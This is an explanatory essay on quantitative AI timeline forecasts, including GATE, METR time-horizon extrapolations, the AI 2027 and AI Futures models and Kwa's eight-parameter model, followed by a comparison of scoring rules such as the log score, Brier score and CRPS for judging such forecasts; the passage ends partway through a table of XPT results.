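By default, *GATE* uses one value for each input and produces one path. Epoch AI's documentation gives a default requirement of 10^36.5 FLOP, with a range of 10^33 to 10^41, both taken from Cotra's distribution. The limit on gains from better algorithms is even less certain, with a default of 10,000 and a range of 100 to a trillion. *GATE* does not assign probabilities to runs with other values. Epoch AI calls the results conditional forecasts and considers the model's numbers much less reliable than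 its qualitative patterns.

An optional add-on gives the model's simulated investors probabilities for how far automation can go. In one example, investors initially give a 50% chance that AI can automate at most half of all tasks, 30% that the limit is 80% of tasks, and 20% that there is no limit. If automation passes one half, the model divides the first 50% equally between the other two possibilities, raising them to 55% and 45%. Bayes' rule would keep their ratio at three to two, giving 60% and 40%, so these investors become too optimistic about full automation. Their doubts reduce investment and slow growth, but automation always reaches the highest level they thought possible, so the forecaster still gets only one path.

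With its default inputs, *GATE* predicts AGI in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project. This only weakly confirms the other models, because Davidson's original requirement and the one in *GATE* are both based on the biological anchors. A mistake in those anchors would affect all three dates. Another problem is that Cotra's requirement assumes the algorithms of 2020, while *GATE* measures effective compute relative to 2025, and the documentation includes no mention of a conversion. If algorithms improve by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, five years of progress would lower the requirement by two orders of magnitude.

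### What replaced the brain comparisons

By 2023, Ahuja and Schmidt considered the biological anchors less informative than in 2021, because forecasters could extrapolate from the abilities of real AI systems. The AI Futures Project's 2025 model still estimates how much effective compute developers need and when they will have it, but it bases the requirement on trends in AI time horizons instead of on the brain. It also gives compute a smaller role, since in most of its simulations most progress towards AGI comes from better software.

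## Models that derive timelines from time horizons and automation

A forecast based on time horizons needs three numbers: how long a task AI can do now, how long a task it must do to reach the milestone, and how fast the first number grows. If growth is steady,

months until the milestone = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

Suppose the best AI can complete 15-minute tasks, the milestone requires 10-year tasks, and the time horizon doubles every 4.5 months. At 2,000 working hours per year, the horizon has to double about 16 times, which takes about six years.

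Published models add other mechanisms, chiefly the effect of AI on the speed of AI research, and are run many times with randomly drawn inputs. The resulting distribution of dates is wide but may not capture all of the forecaster's uncertainty. Researchers can check this with a sensitivity test, in which they change one input, hold the others fixed, and record how far the dates move. In these models, changing the assumed shape of the growth curve can move the dates more than changing the inputs that researchers have measured.

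### How well METR can measure a time horizon

The measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It records how long people take to complete software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI, and fits a curve of the AI's success rate against the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter version.

Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 12.5 times the bottom, which amounts to 16 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 4.5 months. METR has few very long tasks, and the human times for them are more often guesses. The model also solved most of the tasks, so the results give a lower bound on its horizon but only a weak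 upper bound.

METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks and new testing software, and the results generally fell within the earlier intervals. But METR's analysis treats the human time for each task as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) dropped that assumption, which widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

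The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole trend up or down on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. The slope would change if the people METR timed on longer tasks were more skilled than those it timed on shorter ones, but ErnestScribbler could not test this. Skilled people finish sooner, so the long tasks would look shorter than they are for an average person, and true growth would be faster than measured.

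Equal ratios of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AIs, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours. An AI developer that made steady progress would seem to speed up while its time horizons were in the 2 to 30 minute range and slow down afterwards, which could mislead anyone looking for acceleration in the trend.

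Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### The AI 2027 model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. An accompanying simulation, built mainly by the forecasters Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. The simulation had two versions, and the simpler one extrapolated METR's 80% time horizons. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal reconstructed its equations from the code.

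| Input | Value in the AI 2027 model |
|---|---|
| Horizon at the start | 15 minutes, the same in every run |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months (80% interval 2.5 to 9) |
| Horizon required for a superhuman coder | 10 years (Lifland) or 1.5 months (Jurkovic) |
| Chance of superexponential growth | 40% to 45% |
| Shortening of each doubling under superexponential growth | 10%, the same in every run |

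Lifland's interval for the required horizon spanned more than four orders of magnitude, from one month to 1,200 years.

Superexponential growth is any growth that outpaces a steady exponential. In this model it meant that each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a time T, the second takes 0.9T and the third 0.81T, and the total for infinitely many doublings is finite:

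T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10T

The first doubling takes T and all the later ones together take 9T, so the horizon becomes infinite after 10T, whatever its length at the start. That is 45 months if T is 4.5 months, and between 25 and 90 months over the interval of 2.5 to 9 months for T. The formula gives nonsense for later dates. When titotal used the central values to calculate the horizon in 2030, the answer was a complex number.

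An infinite horizon would describe an AI that can outperform people at tasks of every length, so the AI Futures Project expects the trend to shoot upwards eventually. As titotal acknowledged, the model also uses the curve only until it reaches the required horizon. But this argument does not establish when the trend will bend upwards or that each doubling will take 10% less time than the last, and infinitely many other curves also grow faster than an exponential.

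The forecasters' other arguments for the curve were weaker. One was that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. This roughly fits the 10% figure, since six doublings, each taking 10% less time than the last, nearly halve the doubling time. But titotal doubted the claim, because AI learns from examples and there are many more tutorials for short tasks than for year-long projects. The forecasters also cited METR's finding of a 3.5-month doubling time for 2024–25, against 7 months for 2019–25. But a few fast months could equally reflect a one-time gain or a switch to a faster exponential.

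A third argument was that companies were releasing models sooner after finishing them. titotal pointed out that this would make progress look faster than it was. If companies released early models seven months after finishing them and later models after one month, they finished the models further apart than they released them. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

### Changing the start by a factor of a million

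The table shows how many months the curve takes to reach a 10-year horizon if the first doubling takes 4.5 months. It excludes the model's separate adjustment for AI speeding up research.

| Each doubling shorter by | Start at 15 milliseconds | Start at 15 minutes | Start at 4 hours | Horizon infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (steady growth) | 145 | 73 | 55 | never |
| 5% | 73 | 51 | 42 | 90 |
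| 10% | 43 | 37 | 33 | 45 |
| 20% | 22 | 22 | 21 | 22.5 |

With steady growth, an AI that starts with a time horizon of 15 milliseconds takes seven and a half years longer than one that starts at 4 hours, a horizon about a million times as long. With the 10% shortening, it takes only 11 months longer.

Peter Johnson, a critic who ran the published code, made this change in the superexponential runs and kept the rest of the model the same. He reported that the dates moved by perhaps a hundredth of a standard deviation. The curve alone would have moved them more, but the full model also divides the remaining time by how much AI speeds up research. Johnson reported that this divisor regularly exceeded 10 or 20.

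The superexponential runs also had a large influence on the overall median. If 45 of every 100 runs are superexponential and all of them finish early, the median is the date by which only five of the other 55 have finished. The exponential runs can then be spread over decades without changing the median much.

A Reddit user tried a still more extreme starting time horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, though the median moved to 2035. Lifland first replied that the model did respond to the starting horizon, because medians ranging from 2027 to 2035 were very different results. He thought the shared peak around 2027 and 2028 was reasonable because he expected growth in compute and algorithms to slow in about 2029. Another commenter asked whether it made sense to give a superhuman coder a 10% chance of arriving within a year if current AIs could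 only do tasks that take 15 nanoseconds. Lifland then agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the horizon started very low.

He explained that he would have given aggressive superexponential growth a much lower probability if horizons had been that short, so the probability he chose in effect depended on the horizons of 2025. This is a fair point about sensitivity tests in general, because changing one input while holding the others fixed can create a combination that no forecaster believes in.

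However, the defence does not apply to small changes. If METR had measured 30 minutes instead of 15, nobody would have revised their view of the growth curve much. That correction would bring the 10-year horizon forward by 4.5 months under steady growth, but by less than one month on the curve with the 10% shortening.

Johnson also thought the model counted the same evidence twice, because AI's effect on research could by itself explain the recent faster growth in horizons, which the forecasters also used to justify the superexponential curve. Lifland considered these separate effects and wanted both in the model. Johnson further objected that the model allowed for no shortage of chips for experiments or of labour from the AI systems themselves.

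Lifland argued that any forecast of AGI that covers the important factors has to use intuitive estimates, and that publishing a model makes those estimates easier to inspect than a vague justification would. Johnson did not object to publishing the model, but thought that an assumption that could determine the headline result should be in the summary rather than in a table. Lifland agreed that the forecasters could have highlighted the assumption more.

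titotal's main complaint about uncertainty concerned the two inputs that never varied. METR's own chart has error bars around the starting horizon, yet every run began at exactly 15 minutes. The fixed 10% mattered more. In the table, changing it from 5% to 20% moves the date by more than two years, while starting at 4 hours instead of 15 minutes moves it by four months. Lifland told Johnson that in an earlier test, varying the 10% had not seemed to make much difference, though he might have been mistaken. Both could be right, because values above and below 10% can widen the distribution while leaving the median nearly in place. The version of June 2025 let this input vary.

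### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the simulation with a larger one, the AI Futures Model. It has three stages:

- In the first, AI takes over coding. The stage ends with an "automated coder", an AI that could replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project.
- In the second, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. It ends with a "superhuman AI researcher" that makes human researchers obsolete.
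- In the third, AI improves itself towards superintelligence.

The model's first stage still relies on METR's time horizons, but extrapolates them against effective compute instead of calendar time. The horizon therefore grows more slowly if companies buy fewer chips or hire fewer researchers, and faster if AI speeds up research.

With median inputs, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 under superexponential growth, and the new one predicted December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes only about one of the five years' difference to new estimates of inputs such as the rate of horizon growth. It attributes another year to slower projected growth in compute and staff, another to recognizing that experiments need compute (one of the limits Johnson had missed), and the remaining two to AI having less effect on research before the milestone. The old model's makers had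 unknowingly assumed that software improvements never become harder to find, and their code for estimating how much AI speeds up research had a bug. Running the old simulation more times could not have exposed either mistake, because every run contained both.

The new model is still sensitive to the shape of the horizon growth curve. When Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replaced superexponential growth with exponential growth and kept his other inputs, his forecast for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. Using the recent doubling time of about four months brought the forecast forward to 2030. He also noted that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs. At 80% success, the required horizon might be one month, or it might be 100 years.

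In the third stage, the median run is a poor guide to the others because runs fall on both sides of a threshold. If AI has automated all research and only its research taste is still improving, each doubling of research speed in the median run takes 20% longer than the last, so progress slows unless compute grows. In 38% of runs, each doubling takes less time than the last, so progress accelerates even without more compute.

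Kokotajlo and Lifland each adjust the simulation's output for what the model leaves out, producing an "all things considered" forecast. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder and a 90th percentile of 2062. He moved these to mid-2032 and 2085, and his 10th percentile was mid-2027. He did this mainly to allow for mistakes he had not yet found and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo kept his median but widened the distribution at both ends.

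These adjustments are rough estimates of structural uncertainty. Lifland used his judgement to move the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Leaving it at 2062 would have implied that the model was complete. He had also moved the old model's date from December 2028 to 2030, and later thought the adjusted date looked more accurate.

His interval is very lopsided, with five years between the 10th percentile and the median and more than 50 between the median and the 90th. One reason, according to a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, is that the model, like the compute-based ones, projects slower growth in later decades, in this case in both compute and research staff. The reply added that evidence for longer timelines could therefore leave the forecasters less certain of the date.

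### Kwa's eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 research note by Thomas Kwa. One of them, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon become easier or harder. Kwa reported that changing this factor alone could move the date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He thought time horizons were too poorly defined for anyone to settle the factor's value.

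Kwa therefore built a model with eight parameters and no time horizons. It predicts f, the fraction of AI research and development that AI can do, from three equations:

growth of S per year = R × S^(1 − β)

R = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

f = 1 ÷ (1 + (E ÷ CS)^v)

S is the efficiency of the algorithms, C is compute, and their product CS is effective compute. R is the rate at which a company produces research, L is human labour, and α and ζ measure how much research responds to labour and compute respectively. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot yet do, so automating half the tasks doubles the labour available for each remaining one. β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find.

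In the last equation, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the work, and v is how quickly further compute raises that share. Kwa let 1/v range from 1.5 to 4.2. The automated share, f, reaches 99% when effective compute is 99^(1/v) times E, so this modest-looking range puts the compute required anywhere from about 1,000 to 240 million times E. If effective compute kept growing at Kwa's initial rate of about 13-fold a year, going from 50% to 99% automation would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years.

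| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Growth of S in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| f in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Labour's share, α ÷ (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |

Human labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that.

Kwa drew the uncertain inputs independently from triangular distributions, whose density rises in a straight line from zero at the minimum value to a peak, then falls in a straight line to zero at the maximum value. Unlike lognormal distributions, these assign zero probability to values outside the range.

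The median date for 99% automation was 2032. In the sensitivity tests, β and 1/v affected this date most. With β at 0.9, near the top of its range, 99% automation came in 2034, and it came after 2036 only if 1/v exceeded 3.6. Labour's share had little effect because labour and compute both grow fast in the model.

Kwa deliberately made the cautious assumptions that AI never automates all of the work, that its abilities never grow superexponentially, and that doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

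The simulation supports a narrower claim than that. It fixes the rate of algorithmic progress at 5-fold a year, although Kwa named the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two main uncertainties behind timelines. It also uses only one path each for labour and compute, so no run could include a collapse in investment. The agreement with the AI Futures Model is only modest evidence, because Kwa took the parameter values partly from other timelines models and copied the AI Futures Model's path for compute after 2030. Kwa also thought that testing the model on earlier data was infeasible, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

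### Uplift and revenue as anchors

The AI Futures Project came to share some of Kwa's doubts about horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that it is unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is. They therefore added two other ways to estimate the effective compute that an automated coder requires.

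The first is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so a simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. With these estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table changes one input at a time, using other values that the forecasters discussed.

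| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Months until an automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Required uplift of 32 instead of 20 | 25 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5 | 15 |
| Current uplift of 4 instead of 2 | 13 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 instead of 2 | 44 |

Uncertainty about the requirement now matters little, because raising the requirement from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. By comparison, the ends of Lifland's earlier interval for the required horizon, one month and 1,200 years, were nearly 14 doublings apart. The main uncertainty is now the starting uplift. A METR study that probably understated uplift gave 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly a lower bound, while an April 2026 survey of Anthropic employees gave an average of 4.

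There is also little evidence for the growth rate. In Anthropic's surveys, reported uplift was 1.25 for one model and 4 for another about seven months later, but the first figure is a median among 30 heavy users of the company's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. Part of the increase could come from asking different people or averaging differently. Kokotajlo suspected that employees overestimate their uplift, but noted that a constant bias would not explain such fast growth.

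The second new anchor is revenue. The forecasters modeled the leading AI company's yearly revenue as an exponential function of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. They then guessed the leading company's revenue when an automated coder arrived. Companies report revenue in dollars, so it is easier to measure than uplift, but it also depends on prices and on how much compute a company devotes to serving customers.

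The model runs each method separately and combines the results in a weighted mixture, or linear pool. Each forecaster chose their own weights and put the most on uplift. All three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project called somewhat encouraging. Kokotajlo said the agreement was independent, and he became slightly more confident in the date.

Mixing the distributions does not by itself justify such confidence. If three methods produce the same distribution, their linear pool is that same distribution, with the same width. Narrowing it requires believing that the methods' errors are at least partly independent. If the errors were fully independent and each had a standard deviation of s, the error of the three methods' average would have a standard deviation of 0.58s. If each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.8, it would be 0.93s, only slightly less than for a single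 method.

The correlation is probably high. All three methods feed the same model, with the same projections of compute and staff and the same equations for how AI speeds up research, so a mistake there would shift all three dates together. The same people also chose the inputs for each method. They tried not to look at the results as they did so, but admitted that they might still have leaned towards their existing views. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before setting his inputs for uplift. The three methods use different data, so their agreement is some evidence, but much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

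### The revision of November 2026

Less than three months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contradicted the combined model. METR had spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at the company. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters concluded from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which matches an 80% share on a logarithmic scale (2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74). Even the most aggressive of their August distributions had given less than a 4% chance of a factor of 1.7 or more by November.

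In response, they kept the model and its inputs but discarded the runs that did not match the new estimate. In the remaining runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The date was later when they also required a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, because this implied slower growth than most of the runs that matched the November figure alone. They compared these results with simple extrapolations of research taste, automation and self-reported uplift, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. All the forecasters now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

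Filtering runs is a rough form of Bayesian updating that works well when the observation is precise. METR's estimate was imprecise, since METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration from 1.3 to 3. Suppose 96% of runs have a speed-up of 1.2 and 4% have one of 1.7, and that METR's evidence is five times as likely under the higher figure. Bayes' rule then raises the share of fast runs from 4% to 17%, while a strict filter raises it to 100%. When few runs match an observation, the model may also have the wrong form, in which case the runs that pass the filter are no more reliable than the rest. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no strong conclusion.

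The acceleration is hard to estimate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale in each case, it contributes a factor of 1.1, 2.3 or 1.3 respectively. Outsiders cannot easily choose between these figures because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

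The share due to AI is also disputed. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argued that compute for experiments had probably grown faster than usual. A company has good reason to give its researchers more compute when they become more productive. In a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the growth of experiment compute would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 with no extra help from AI.

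Tadepalli also distrusted the informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. The format of the question may have inflated the answers, because people who choose "12x" from a list might hesitate to call themselves 1,100% more productive. OpenAI instead asked its researchers what they would give up to keep its newest models rather than return to an older one. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff, which Tadepalli converted into a labour speed-up of about 1.3.

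Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the revision but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He noted that small differences in acceleration can produce very different dates. The OpenAI survey implies that AI speeds up overall progress by a factor of only 1.10 to 1.12, and Tadepalli expected the true speedup to be slightly higher. If so, the speedup is well below 1.7, and the AI Futures Project had much less reason to discard nearly all of its runs.

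## Scoring on a logarithmic scale, and how AI forecasts have fared

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up in AI research that they inferred from METR's assessment three months later. How much this should count against them depends on the scoring rule. If an event happens, a forecast of 4% gets a Brier score of 0.92 and a forecast of 0.04% gets 0.999, so a forecast a hundred times lower scores only slightly worse. The log penalty (the negative of the log score) is 3.2 for the first forecast and 7.8 for the second.

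Both rules are proper, which means forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they believe. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of scoring a forecast by the probability it gave to what happened. Under that rule, someone who thinks a die has a 17% chance of landing on six would average 0.72 by forecasting 17% and a better 0.80 by forecasting 5%.

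### A hundredfold error in a small probability

Suppose the true chance of an event, p, is 1 in 1,000 and a forecaster gives a probability, q, of 1 in 100,000. The expected loss, compared with a forecast of p, is

log score: p × ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q)) ≈ 0.0036

Brier score: (p − q)² ≈ 0.000001

The two scores have different scales, so their losses are easier to compare as errors on an ordinary question. The log score penalizes the hundredfold error as much as a forecast of 54% when the true chance is 50%, while the Brier score penalizes it only as much as a forecast of 50.1%. A tournament that mixes rare risks with ordinary questions and uses the Brier score therefore gives forecasters almost no reason to think hard about the rare ones.

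But the log score penalises some hundredfold errors more than others. If the forecaster had said 10% instead of 1 in 100,000, the expected loss would be about 0.1, which is 28 times as much. *Scoring rules in scoringutils*, the documentation for a forecast-scoring software package, notes that the log score penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence when errors are measured in probability. This example shows that it can penalise underconfidence more when errors are measured as ratios.

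These losses are averages, which only become apparent over many questions. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, a thousand independent questions produce one event on average, with a 37% chance of producing none. Until an event happens, a forecaster who says 1 in 100,000 scores better than one who says 1 in 1,000, by about 0.001 per question under the log score. One event then lowers the first forecaster's score by 4.6 more than the second's, which cancels the advantage gained over about 4,600 questions without an event. Researchers would need about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one event.

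Forecasting platforms might not accept such small probabilities. Metaculus limits yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so forecasters there cannot enter 1 in 100,000. Karger and colleagues list this among the problems that tournaments on existential risk must solve. Forecasters need a way to express fine distinctions between tiny probabilities and a score that rewards them for doing so.

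### The continuous ranked probability score

For quantities such as training compute, the main alternative to the log score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole distribution with the outcome y:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1(x ≥ y))² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the quantity is at most x. The term 1(x ≥ y) equals 1 if x is at or above the outcome y and 0 otherwise. At each x, the squared difference is the Brier score for the question "will the quantity be at most x?", and the integral adds up these scores over all x. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives a single number with no uncertainty, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the outcome.

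The size of a forecast's error depends on the scale used to measure it. If a training run turns out to need 10^26 FLOP, a guess of 10^25 misses by 9 × 10^25 on a linear scale, and a guess of 10^27 misses by 9 × 10^26, ten times as much. On a logarithmic scale, both miss by one order of magnitude. The linear scale also limits the error of very low guesses. A guess of a single operation misses by about 10^26, so it scores better than a guess of 2.1 × 10^26, which is only about a factor of two too high.

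The choice of scale can also reverse the ranking of two full distributions. Suppose Ana and Boris both give lognormal distributions with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. Ana's median is 10^25 FLOP, Boris's is 10^26.5, and the outcome is 10^26.

| Score | Ana | Boris | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS in FLOP | 7.2 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^26 | Ana |
| CRPS in orders of magnitude | 0.73 | 0.30 | Boris |
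| Log score, density per FLOP | −62.9 | −61.4 | Boris, by 1.5 |
| Log score, density per order of magnitude | −2.2 | −0.7 | Boris, by 1.5 |

Boris's lead in log score is the same on either scale. Multiplying a density per FLOP by y × ln 10 converts it into a density per order of magnitude. This factor depends only on the outcome, so it adds the same constant to every forecaster's log score.

The CRPS still has advantages over the log score, which gives no credit for probability placed close to the outcome and can let one confident mistake ruin an average. When Metaculus analysed its AI questions in 2023, its two ways of pooling forecasts, the community median and an extremized version, had nearly the same CRPS (0.096 and 0.103). The median did clearly better on the log score because extremizing had made some overconfident forecasts worse.

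### Epidemic forecasts on two scales

Epidemiologists have a similar problem, since case numbers grow exponentially and vary enormously between countries. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) proposes taking the logarithm of both the forecast and the outcome before calculating the CRPS. The resulting score measures relative error. It also measures how well the forecaster predicted the growth rate, because an error in the logarithm equals the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the elapsed time. For instance, a compute forecast that is off by one order of magnitude after five years had the growth rate wrong by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year.

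Bosse and colleagues tested this on seven models' forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations, made between March 2021 and December 2022. The models gave percentiles, so the study used the weighted interval score, an approximation of the CRPS. On the ordinary scale, large countries and epidemic peaks dominated the averages, and the largest penalties were for predicting further growth when cases had begun to fall. The logarithmic scale gave more weight to failures to predict a new wave while numbers were still low.

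On the logarithmic scale, models mostly kept the same rankings on a single forecast, but their average scores over many forecasts changed considerably. A combined forecast from all the teams scored best on both scales. One model that often overshot did better on the logarithmic scale, while a simple baseline that often gave substantial probability to there being zero cases did worse.

The method has some pitfalls. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every number, and the size of the added number affects how much weight small countries get. Taking the logarithm of the finished score, instead of the forecast and the outcome, makes the score improper. In a simulation where the true spread was 1, forecasters would have scored best by reporting 0.9. Tournament organisers also have to choose the scale without knowing the outcomes, because otherwise their choice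 could favour a particular forecaster.

The scale on which people enter a forecast is a separate choice. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues, 2024) examines 1,275 forecasts that 442 people made on Metaculus in 2022. Some questions had a logarithmic axis, and a symmetrical curve on that axis has a very long upper tail when converted back to case numbers. One week before the deadline for the question about Canada, the combined forecast's 10th percentile was 38 total cases, although the country had already reported 260.

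Yet the forecasts on logarithmic axes tended to score better, because most people had underestimated the outbreak and the long tails happened to include the true figures. McAndrew and colleagues suspect that the forecasters did not intend such wide distributions, in which case their good scores are partly luck. Platforms could help forecasters avoid unintended widths by showing them what their curve implies in ordinary numbers before they submit it.

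### How Metaculus scores log-scaled questions

Metaculus converts a question's range into an axis from 0 to 1 and measures probability density along it. If the question has a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios. When the outcome cannot fall outside the range, the score against a flat forecast is

baseline score = 100 × ln(density at the outcome) ÷ 2

On a logarithmic axis from 10^24 to 10^34 FLOP, a flat forecast gives each order of magnitude 10%. On a linear axis over the same range, it gives the top order of magnitude 90%. Whether a forecast beats "chance", meaning the flat forecast, can therefore depend on the axis, although the difference between two forecasters' log scores is the same on both.

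Metaculus also adds 0.01 to every density to prevent extreme scores. Suppose a forecaster's distribution on that axis is a bell curve centred on 10^29, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The score is about +69 if the outcome is 10^29 and −30 if it is two orders of magnitude away. It is −224 at four orders and −230 at five; without the added 0.01, those two scores would be −331 and −556. The adjustment limits how much one bad result can lower a forecaster's score, but it also reduces the penalty for neglecting the far tails, which matter most to the mean of a wide distribution.

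When a question allows outcomes outside its range, Metaculus scores those outcomes like a yes-or-no question. If the range ends at 10^34 FLOP and the outcome is higher, someone who put 20% above the range gets credit for that 20% whether they expected 10^35 FLOP or 10^50. This is another reason a question about an uncertain compute requirement needs a wide range.

### Questions that resolve too late

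No scoring rule helps if a question won't resolve until 2100. Karger and colleagues proposed a method called reciprocal scoring, which assigns highly accurate forecasters at random to separate teams and scores each team on how well it predicts the other team's median. Organisers can use it to "shadow" a long-run question. For example, they can ask for the probability of a catastrophe by 2050 along with a prediction of the other team's answer, and score that prediction within days. If the teams cannot collude or easily coordinate on a lazy answer, their best strategy should be to work out what careful forecasters would conclude.

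Reciprocal scoring cannot detect an error that both teams share. In the XPT, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did. Under reciprocal scoring, a superforecaster would have scored well by predicting an answer close to 2.3%, while one who had good reasons for 30% and assumed the others would see them too would have scored badly. Karger and colleagues accept that such measures are imperfect and want to check them against objective results wherever possible.

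They also suggest early-warning indicators, short-run questions whose answers should correlate with the long-run outcome but not much with one another. For a scenario where AI disrupts white-collar work by 2040, experts named three such indicators in 2015. The indicators can be scored objectively, but their link to the long-run outcome is itself a forecast.

A forecast of a date can also be scored on the years that have already passed. Epoch AI's Direct Approach, for example, gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. It did not arrive, so the forecast scores about 0.1 worse on the log score (the negative natural logarithm of 0.9) than one that gave those years no chance. Such a small difference is almost no evidence about whether the forecast's median of 2029 is right.

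Questions that can resolve early bias the record. A question about whether AI will do something by 2040 can resolve yes in 2026, but it can't resolve no until 2040. Suppose there are 100 such questions, half of which will eventually resolve yes, and ten have done so by now. A forecaster who gave 90% on all 100 will score better on those ten than one who gave 50%, although the 50% forecasts are better overall. Metaculus corrects for a related problem within each question. It averages scores over the full period the question was due to stay open, counting the time after an early resolution as zero, so forecasters can't gain by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. A fair comparison across questions should use questions with the same fixed end date.

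### The XPT's resolved questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. They covered AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts in the relevant field and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

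Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The table gives the probabilities the groups assigned to the results AI achieved on three benchmarks and at the Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (academic multiple choice) | 25% | 7.2% |
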